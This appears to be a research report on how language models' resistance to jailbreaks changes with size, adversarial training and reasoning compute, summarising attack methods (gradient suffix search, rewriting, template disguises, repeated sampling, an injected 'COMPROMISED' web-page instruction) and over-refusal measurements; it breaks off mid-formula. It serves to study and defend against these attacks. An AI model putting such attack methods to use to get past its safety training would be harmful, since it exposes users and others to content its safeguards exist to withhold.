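# How jailbreak robustness changes with model size, adversarial training and inference compute

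## What a jailbreak is and how resistance to it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies that offer these models as assistants also give them safety training, which teaches them to refuse some requests or answer them harmlessly. A jailbreak is an input crafted to defeat that training and make the model produce what it would normally refuse. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues noted in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that every leading model had known jailbreaks early that year. Models have become far more capable since then, but not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Researchers have tested whether resistance grows with a model's size, with training against attacks, and with the time a model spends reasoning before it answers.

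Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal how a new detective novel ends. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks for the ending, but writes it out when the reader asks for a short play in which a librarian reads the last page aloud. This second request is a jailbreak. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as a "direct" attack because the attacker is the system's user.

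In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works for an innocent user. Zaremba and colleagues built a harmless test in which the model had to answer a factual question using a web page. They had added an instruction to the page to output the word "COMPROMISED", and the injection succeeded if the model wrote that word. According to NIST, which calls this attack "indirect prompt injection", models are vulnerable because they receive data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing in the input's format marks the web page's text as data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls the attack "prompt injection" and distinguishes it from a jailbreak because it defeats the user's intentions rather than the developer's.

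### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden behavior. Researchers apply an attack to each request in a list of harmful requests (HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two widely used test sets) and label each response a success or a failure. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. If an attacker tries fifty disguises for one request and one works, that request counts as a full success. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, leave out cases the model already got wrong before the attack, since those mistakes might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

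Large experiments produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers label them with an automated judge, often a second language model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines the judge as a function that compares the response with the original harmful request. The judge is not given the disguised version, because the disguise can hide what the attacker wanted.

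The choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and put them to three models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model following StrongREJECT's written scoring instructions gave 2.7% for the same attack. When the researchers read one model's responses, they found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT score guards against this by grading content:

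$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here *r* is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, as does a response rated 1 on both scales. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it scored above 0.5, so a response rated 3 on both scales falls just short.

Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. Write α for the true success rate. The rate that a researcher should expect to observe is then

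$$\text{(true positive rate)}\cdot\alpha + \text{(false positive rate)}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which α is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates come out at 46% and 60%. That happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model, against 90% and 30% on the other. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison between models fair.

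### The attacker's budget

Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392, even though the attack itself has not improved.

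Published comparisons sometimes ignore how many attempts each method gets. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 undisguised requests from Llama 2 7B, an older open model, at a high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, while the best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%. Many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, which inflates both numbers, but the small gap still suggests that the jailbreak added little to what repeated sampling can achieve. Nguyen and colleagues asked the same model each question from a different test set 100 times, at an ordinary randomness setting, and got a success on half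 of the requests according to their stricter judge. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much repeated tries help an attacker. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of harmful requests on a single try. The first has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try, while the second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest. After 392 tries per request, the success rate is about 98% against the first model and still 1% against the second.

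The number of tries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known automated attack queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps to tune a string of only 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Studies of scale therefore often measure attack compute, the amount of computation the attacker uses to search for an input that works.

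### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model whose weights are public. NIST notes that some attacks found on such models also work on closed models, so keeping weights secret gives only partial protection.

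Jailbreak attacks can be fixed or adaptive, and the difference affects how to interpret test results. A fixed attack comes from a ready-made collection, often one that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker studies the particular model or defense and adjusts the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A low success rate for a fixed collection shows that those attacks rarely work, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

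### Where a developer can spend computation

The simplest way to use more compute is to build a larger model, one with more parameters (also called weights), usually trained on more text. A larger model takes more compute to train and more to generate each answer.

Adversarial training is aimed at attacks directly. The developer attacks the model, pairs each attacked input with the correct behavior, and trains on the pairs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal for image classifiers as

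$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An input *x* comes with its correct answer *y*. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from *y*, and max means the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The average 𝔼 of these worst cases is taken over examples drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of inputs and answers the model is meant to handle. The model's parameters are θ, and min means training looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible. In practice the developer alternates between the two problems by attacking the current model, taking a training step on the result, and attacking again, because the training step has changed the model's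 weak points.

For images, the set 𝒮 is easy to define because each pixel may change only by some small amount. If the loss stays near zero for every such change, no allowed attack can succeed. For text, Zaremba and colleagues write the same objective with *t*(*x*) in place of *x* + δ, where *t* is any transformation of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Rewording the question about the novel as a request for a play is one such transformation, since the correct answer is still a refusal. Nobody can list all these transformations in advance, so developers train against the attacks they know, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to a game of "whack-a-mole". Only experiments can show how far the resulting resistance extends to new attacks.

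The remaining option is to increase inference compute, the computation that a model uses while answering. A reasoning model works through a request in a written reasoning trace before giving its final answer. A developer can let the trace run longer without retraining the model or knowing what attack to expect. A longer trace gives the model more space to check the request against its specification, the written rules or principles it is meant to follow. The extra computation is needed for every answer.

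### How to read a scaling plot

A scaling trend describes how a quantity such as attack success rate changes as a resource grows by multiples, for example to ten times the parameters or a hundred times the compute. Researchers plot these trends on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply the value by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced.

Howe and colleagues use a plot of this kind to compare attackers with defenders. The horizontal axis gives the compute spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis gives the attack compute needed to reach a fixed success rate, in one case 2%. Some invented numbers show how it works:

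| Defense compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 |

Each time the defender uses 100 times more compute, the attacker needs only 10 times more to keep the same success rate. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten and a tenfold increase is one, so on logarithmic axes the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/2. This is the offense-defense slope. At a slope of 1, the success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. A slope below 1 favors the attacker, because the same doubling raises the success rate, and a slope above 1 favors the defender.

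Attacks can take a lot of compute even when the slope is below 1, because the height of the line matters as well as its slope. The invented attacker starts out using a thousand times as much compute as the defender, and the line would have to stay straight up to a defense compute of 1,000,000 before the two used the same amount. Even then the crossing point would mean little, because Howe and colleagues count attack compute for a single attacked example, while the defender trains the model once and protects every conversation.

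### Refusing too much

A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Such a model would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless" (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *XSTest*). Xu and colleagues warn that a defense can similarly earn a high robustness score by always returning safe-looking text with no content.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. To measure it, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. One of the safe questions was where to buy a can of coke. Mistral's 7B model, as released, fully refused 0.8% of the safe questions and complied with even the most unsafe ones. After the researchers added a safety instruction, the model gave fewer unsafe answers but also refused 9.6% of the safe questions.

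Across different models, the trade-off nearly disappears. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Making a given model more cautious still tends to make it refuse more harmless prompts, but some models tell harmful requests from harmless ones much better than others do. Attack success could therefore fall because a model became more cautious or because it got better at telling the two apart, and readers can tell which only if the over-refusal rate is reported too.

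### The model and the filters around it

Some of a system's resistance to jailbreaks may come from an external classifier rather than the main model. This is a separate model that screens inputs before they reach the main model, or outputs before they reach the user, and can block them whatever the main model does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built several. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. A later version, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of real traffic in a trial and increased computation by 3.5%.

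A low attack success rate for a whole product doesn't show that its main model is robust, because the classifier may have blocked requests that the model would have complied with. The classifier also works only on requests that pass through it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model alone. A company that wants to prevent misuse of its product may hardly care which part blocked a request, but the difference matters for conclusions about the model.

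Value-based robustness is resistance that comes from the model's own dispositions rather than from external classifiers or memorized attacks. Developers who want this kind of robustness need to know whether greater size, adversarial training or longer reasoning strengthens those dispositions or only makes the model better at recognizing attacks like those in its training data.

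## What mathematical arguments and image classifiers suggest about scale

### Why a larger model could be harder to fool

The best-known mathematical argument that size helps is about smoothness. A network is easy to fool if a tiny change to its input can cause a large change in its output. The Lipschitz constant, which is smaller for smoother networks, is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. If the constant is 100, moving the input by 0.01 can move the output by as much as 1.

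Take *n* training examples, each consisting of *d* numbers and a label, and a network with *p* parameters. Fitting the labels generally takes only about *n* parameters, just as solving *n* equations takes *n* unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about *d* times as many. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, every network *f* that fits the data closely enough has

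$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With *d* = 100 and one parameter per example, the Lipschitz constant can't be much below 10. Lowering this bound to 1 takes 100 parameters per example.

The proof works by counting functions. A smooth function varies very little over typical high-dimensional data, so any one function with Lipschitz constant *L* has at most about an exp(−*nd*/*L*²) chance of matching *n* partly random labels. A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which is the bound above rearranged.

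This assumes that the labels contain noise and that the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. It also assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. Finally, it assumes that small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the network's output.

Size is therefore necessary for a smooth fit under these assumptions, but it isn't sufficient. The bound is only a lower limit, and a large network can be much less smooth than it allows. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, but they build it by hand, with a small bump at each training point, and ordinary training may not find anything like it. A smooth fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee correct answers on new inputs under attack, and they call the relation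 between the two an open problem.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real image collections, a comparison they call highly speculative. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they estimated that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues had found that robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks trained robustly on it had at most about 1 billion. Size alone may therefore explain why no robust ImageNet models existed.

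The factor *d* depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and gets a lower bound of only √(*n*/*p*), so a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. The original theorem also measures fit by squared error, though Das and colleagues have since extended such results to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). The bigger obstacle to applying these results to jailbreaks is that a Lipschitz constant is most informative about small changes to the input, and turning a question about a novel's ending into a request for a play is a large change.

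A more recent theorem does concern language-model architecture. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, let an attacker shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ and proved that

$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

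Here *d* is again the number of input variables, *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *m* is the width of an attention head, a part of the model that combines information from different places in the prompt. If the tolerable rise in error is fixed, the shift that the model can provably withstand grows as √*m*, so doubling that shift requires heads four times as wide. Keeping the error constant as the attack grows requires extra examples in proportion to ρ², the square of the attack's size.

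The theorem assumes that the model has a single layer of linear attention, that every task is a linear regression on Gaussian data, and that training has found the best possible parameters. Such a model computes ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that doesn't contain *m*. The width enters through a further assumption about how the heads' sensitivity scales. Zhang and colleagues name the ridge-regression step as the main one that fails for real language models, which have many layers and nonlinear attention.

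They also tested 21 real models of up to 7 billion parameters. They flipped some of the example labels in the prompt and recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In one family this tolerance rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion, though with fewer examples the 7-billion model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. These numbers are hard to interpret because the setup flips at most half of the labels, so values above 0.5 can't be direct observations, and a model that scores below 70% without any attack gets a tolerance near zero by definition. The 3-billion model also scored the same with and without instruction tuning. The test measures how well a model copes with bad examples and doesn't involve refusal.

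### Why a persistent attacker could still succeed

Some results point the other way, because they apply to models of any size. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Each sentence of the prompt then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. A sentence typical of the bad component multiplies its odds by a factor of about *e*^β or more, where β measures how sharply the two components differ. However small α is, enough of these sentences make the bad component dominate. If behavior runs from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), a prompt of

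$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average to within ε of the bad component's level.

The attack's length grows only logarithmically as the bad component gets rarer, so rarity gives defenders little protection. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, a bad component with a weight of one in a billion takes between five and six sentences to bring out, and making it a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one also helps little, adding about one sentence to the attack. Fixed instructions at the start of the prompt help more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to their length. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for Llama models. In their experiment on a 13-billion-parameter chat model, roughly three sentences were enough to undo its agreeableness.

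The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. The common summary, that any behavior with non-zero probability can be elicited, omits these assumptions. A model that grew more cautious as suspicious text accumulated would contain no such component. Whether real models contain one is an empirical question. Nobody can extract the true components, so the experiment used a separately trained stand-in. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so an external classifier or a limit on prompt length could still stop the attack.

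Model size doesn't appear in the formula, but it could affect α or β. Better safety training should lower α and so lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. It may also raise β, which would shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behavior both rarer and easier to single out.

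An attacker can also make repeated attempts at the same request. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that every attempt fails, (1 − *p*)^*k*, falls exponentially with *k*.

Success rates over a whole test set behave differently. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that they roughly followed a power law,

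$$-\log(\text{attack success rate})=aN^{-b},$$

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model, and that a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate after 7,200 or 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share still holding out. A power law means that this share falls much more slowly than exponentially.

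Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why. Each request does give way exponentially, but *p* differs from one request to the next, and the hardest requests hold the average back. The effect is easy to reproduce with two invented models whose average *p* is 1%:

| Attempts per request | Success rate if *p* is 1% for every request | Success rate if *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 2% |
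|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 56.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 99.0% |

After *k* attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, *p*, is below about 1/*k*. When *p* is spread evenly, the share of such requests is proportional to 1/*k*, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many unsuccessful requests. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). This also explains why the success rate against Llama 3 8B was an exception and rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

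The power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, and attributes a reported switch to exponential behavior to the limited number of requests in the test set. Whether or not the exponent drifts, a model's robustness to a patient attacker depends on the requests with the smallest *p*. If a larger model cuts *p* from 1% to 0.01% on every request, the attacker needs about 100 times as many attempts, which may still be feasible. The model would reliably withstand a patient attacker only on requests where *p* is practically zero.

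### More disguises than a defender can cover

Attackers also have variety on their side. They can disguise a request through role-play or metaphor, for instance, and can combine several disguises in one prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model this as a game. The attacker has a goal *i*, which comes up with probability *p*(*i*), and hides it with a combination of *k* disguising "skills". The defender divides a fixed budget *c* among all pairs of goals and combinations, and the effort spent on a pair is the probability of catching it. The attacker knows where the coverage is thinnest and attacks there. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy, the attacker's success rate is

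$$1-\frac{c}{|S^{(k)}|}\,\max_i p(i),$$

where |*S*^(*k*)| is the number of possible combinations. Any combination left uncovered would be an open door, so the defender can do no better than to spread the budget evenly over all the combinations for the commonest goal.

Suppose there is one goal, the defender has a budget of 10, and the attacker knows 20 skills. Attacks that use a single skill succeed 50% of the time. The skills can be combined into 190 pairs or 1,140 triples, which raise the success rate to about 95% and 99% respectively. Doubling the defender's budget would barely lower the success rate for triples.

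The result relies on the assumption that effort against one combination gives no protection against any other. The general version of the game allows for transfer. If all effort carried over fully, one unit of budget would be enough to stop every disguise in the example. The outcome therefore depends on how far resistance to one kind of disguise extends to others. A larger model might transfer more of what it learns, but it might also understand more disguises. The game has no term for model size, so it can't be used to determine which effect is stronger.

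The result may overstate the defender's disadvantage in practice for two other reasons. The basic game assumes that an attack is equally useful however many skills it combines, but a heavily disguised request may get a useless answer. Wu and colleagues analyze that trade-off separately. They also show that a defender can remove the combinatorial disadvantage by appearing to comply while returning something harmless, which lures the attacker toward false weak points where the defender has concentrated its effort. This works only while the attacker can't tell a decoy from a real success.

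### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had studied scale and attacks on image classifiers for years before chatbots became common. The standard problem uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which people usually don't notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The best robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% over about six years.

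Scale contributed to that progress. Howe and colleagues cite studies in which more unlabeled training data, deeper networks and wider networks each improved robustness. But Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found very small returns to compute. They trained 320 networks in different ways and took the best result at each level of training compute. Across these results, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. Adding a million synthetic images noticeably improved the trend.

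There are reasons not to rely too heavily on that exponent. The networks' best robust accuracy was 60.14%, when other teams had already reached 71% with better recipes. A published recipe that should have given 63.58% gave only 59.92% when Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt it. They also ran each setup only once and used a single small dataset. Their curve therefore describes how robust accuracy changes with compute under their particular recipes.

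Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for better recipes directly. They varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic training pictures and the pictures' quality, and fitted a formula which, for perfect synthetic pictures, becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

*L* is the loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked pictures, *N* is now the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training pictures. The fitted constants α and β set how quickly the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow, and *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. The fit showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, and a bigger training run set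 a new record of 73.71%.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The record network used a little over 10²¹, so this extrapolates across almost nine factors of ten, and the exact figure deserves little weight. The ceiling has some independent support. After three team members looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, the team estimated that people would classify about 90% of the whole attacked test set correctly. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had left no clear trace of the original object or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding these raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore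 explain part of the apparent ceiling, but the network still trails the human estimate by 17 points.

Both teams concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, in which size is only a precondition for robustness, and it gives less reason to hope that image classifiers were vulnerable only because they were too small.

### Why images are a poor guide to language

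Jailbreaks differ from attacks on image classifiers in ways that mostly make defense harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the difference to what counts as a failure. The correct label for a picture depends on the picture, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled a classifier that answers "dog". It therefore makes sense to limit how much the attacker may change the pixels. With jailbreaks, the attacker can write anything, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was.

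Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, while a misclassified horse is plainly an error. Prompts can be invalid tests, as pictures can. For example, a prompt that already contains the harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it reveals very little about the model.

Automated search for attacks is harder in text than in images. Pixels vary almost continuously, so a search can use gradients to find the worst-case change efficiently. Text comes in separate tokens, and Rando and colleagues report that automated searches over it are inefficient and that human attackers still did better. A low success rate for an automated attack on a language model may therefore reflect a weak search, which is much less of a concern with images. A language model can also decline to answer or consider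 what a request is for, whereas the classifier has to pick one of ten labels. Because some differences favor attackers and others favor defenders, the exponents from CIFAR-10 don't carry over to language models, for which Howe and colleagues measured offense-defense slopes directly.

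## Experiments that change only the size of the model

The simplest way to measure how size affects jailbreak robustness is to compare models that differ in little else. Developers often release a family of models trained in much the same way at several sizes, and researchers can run the same attack on each model.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, using Anthropic models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from the models in conversation. Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain model with one sample conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The third generated 16 answers and kept those that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth by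 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant rewarding it for answers the scoring model rated highly.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, and the researchers scored each conversation by its most harmful answer. On this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no trend. However, the models that chose among 16 answers were so hard to attack that the RLHF model matched them only at 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that this method worked partly because the chosen answers were evasive.

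There are reasons to treat this result as weak. The RLHF models had been trained to get high scores from the same kind of scoring model that was then used to evaluate them. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any version. The ratings were also noisy. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on how well the attacks had worked was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Three sizes are also very few for establishing a trend.

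### From 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. Their main family was Pythia, ten open models made for research. As classifiers, these ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ almost only in size. The second family was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are far more capable, but comparing them isolates the effect of size less well. Alibaba hasn't released the training data, and Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion each.

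A model with 7.6 million parameters can't hold a useful conversation, so most of the tests were classification tasks. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of the task. Two of the tasks were telling spam from ordinary email and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In two others, the model compared two conversations and picked the one in which the assistant was more helpful (in one task) or more harmless (in the other). The last two were checking whether two passwords matched and picking the longer of two words.

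All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the input to make the classifier change its answer. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. BEAST, a black-box attack, built a string token by token and kept the most promising versions. GCG, a white-box attack, used gradients to improve the string step by step. In the film-review task, for example, an attack succeeded if the model had correctly labeled a review negative but labeled it positive once the string was added.

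Under the GCG attack, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, increasing the parameter count more than 50-fold, from 124 million to 6.7 billion, made the attack more successful. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and the harmlessness task, but not on spam, and the helpfulness results were unclear. Results for the other attacks were similarly mixed.

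Gains in accuracy don't seem to explain why larger models resist attacks better on some tasks but not others. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, accuracy before any attack rose from about 86% to 96% on film reviews and from about 88% to 96% on word length, but only the film-review classifier became harder to attack. Absolute attack success rates can't be compared across tasks, because Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on some tasks and two on others to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

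### Why the safety-trained models improved steadily

The results were much more consistent on the one generation task, where every increase in model size lowered the attack success rate. Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests from StrongREJECT to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had safety-trained, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses.

The scoring probably understates this trend because it covers only requests that the model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of all the requests and the 14-billion-parameter model about 98%, so the scoring left out many requests that the small model answered without an attack, but very few for the large one.

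Howe and colleagues attribute the steady improvement to the safety training. In their experiments with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, and ordinary safety training may work the same way. On this account, larger models are more resistant because they get more out of the safety training they receive, and size alone doesn't create resistance. That would also explain why only the RLHF models improved with size in the Anthropic experiment.

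The explanation is plausible but not fully tested. The StrongREJECT task differs from the others in more than safety training, since the models write free text and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. Alibaba may also have trained its larger chat models more carefully. A direct test would give models of every size the same safety training, then repeat the comparison with different amounts of it.

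### Dearer steps and extra steps

A larger model can take more computation to attack because the attacker needs more steps or because each step involves running a bigger model. Only needing more steps is a sign that the model is harder to jailbreak.

Howe and colleagues separate the two by dividing the attack compute by the compute that went into pretraining the model. For Pythia, both quantities grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the division cancels out size and leaves a measure of how many steps the attacker took. They then fit

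$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where *ρ* is the attack success rate, *κ* is the attack compute as a share of pretraining compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The slope *a* measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker then spends ten times as much, the success rate rises to about 9% when *a* is 1 but only to about 3% when *a* is 0.5.

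Larger models usually had smaller slopes, so extra compute helped the attacker less. One exception was BEAST on spam, where the slope grew with size. Larger Pythia models consistently took more steps to attack than smaller ones, whereas Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the same concern with cost to jailbreaks of chat models. They let an attacker take up to *λ* steps per request and stop at the first success. *R*(*λ*) is the share of requests that have succeeded by then, and *C̄*(*λ*) is the average computation spent per request. Their main measure, compute to 50% risk, is

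$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\},$$

the average cost at the point where the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. If it never gets that far within ten steps, the cost counts as infinite.

Three attacks were run on chat versions of Qwen2.5, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The gradient attack was GCG. In the rewriting attack, a second language model repeatedly reworded the request based on the target's replies. The template attack inserted the request into randomly chosen, prewritten prompts that disguised it. Compute is given in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the percentages are success rates after ten steps.

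| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Attacking it takes 20 times the resources with the gradient attack, 2.5 times with the rewriting attack and 2.8 times with the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against attacks that need many resources and little against those that need few.

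How much of each increase comes from dearer steps depends on what a step includes. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes. One step of the template attack therefore costs about

$$2N_{\text{target}}L_{\text{answer}}+2N_{\text{judge}}L_{\text{judge}},$$

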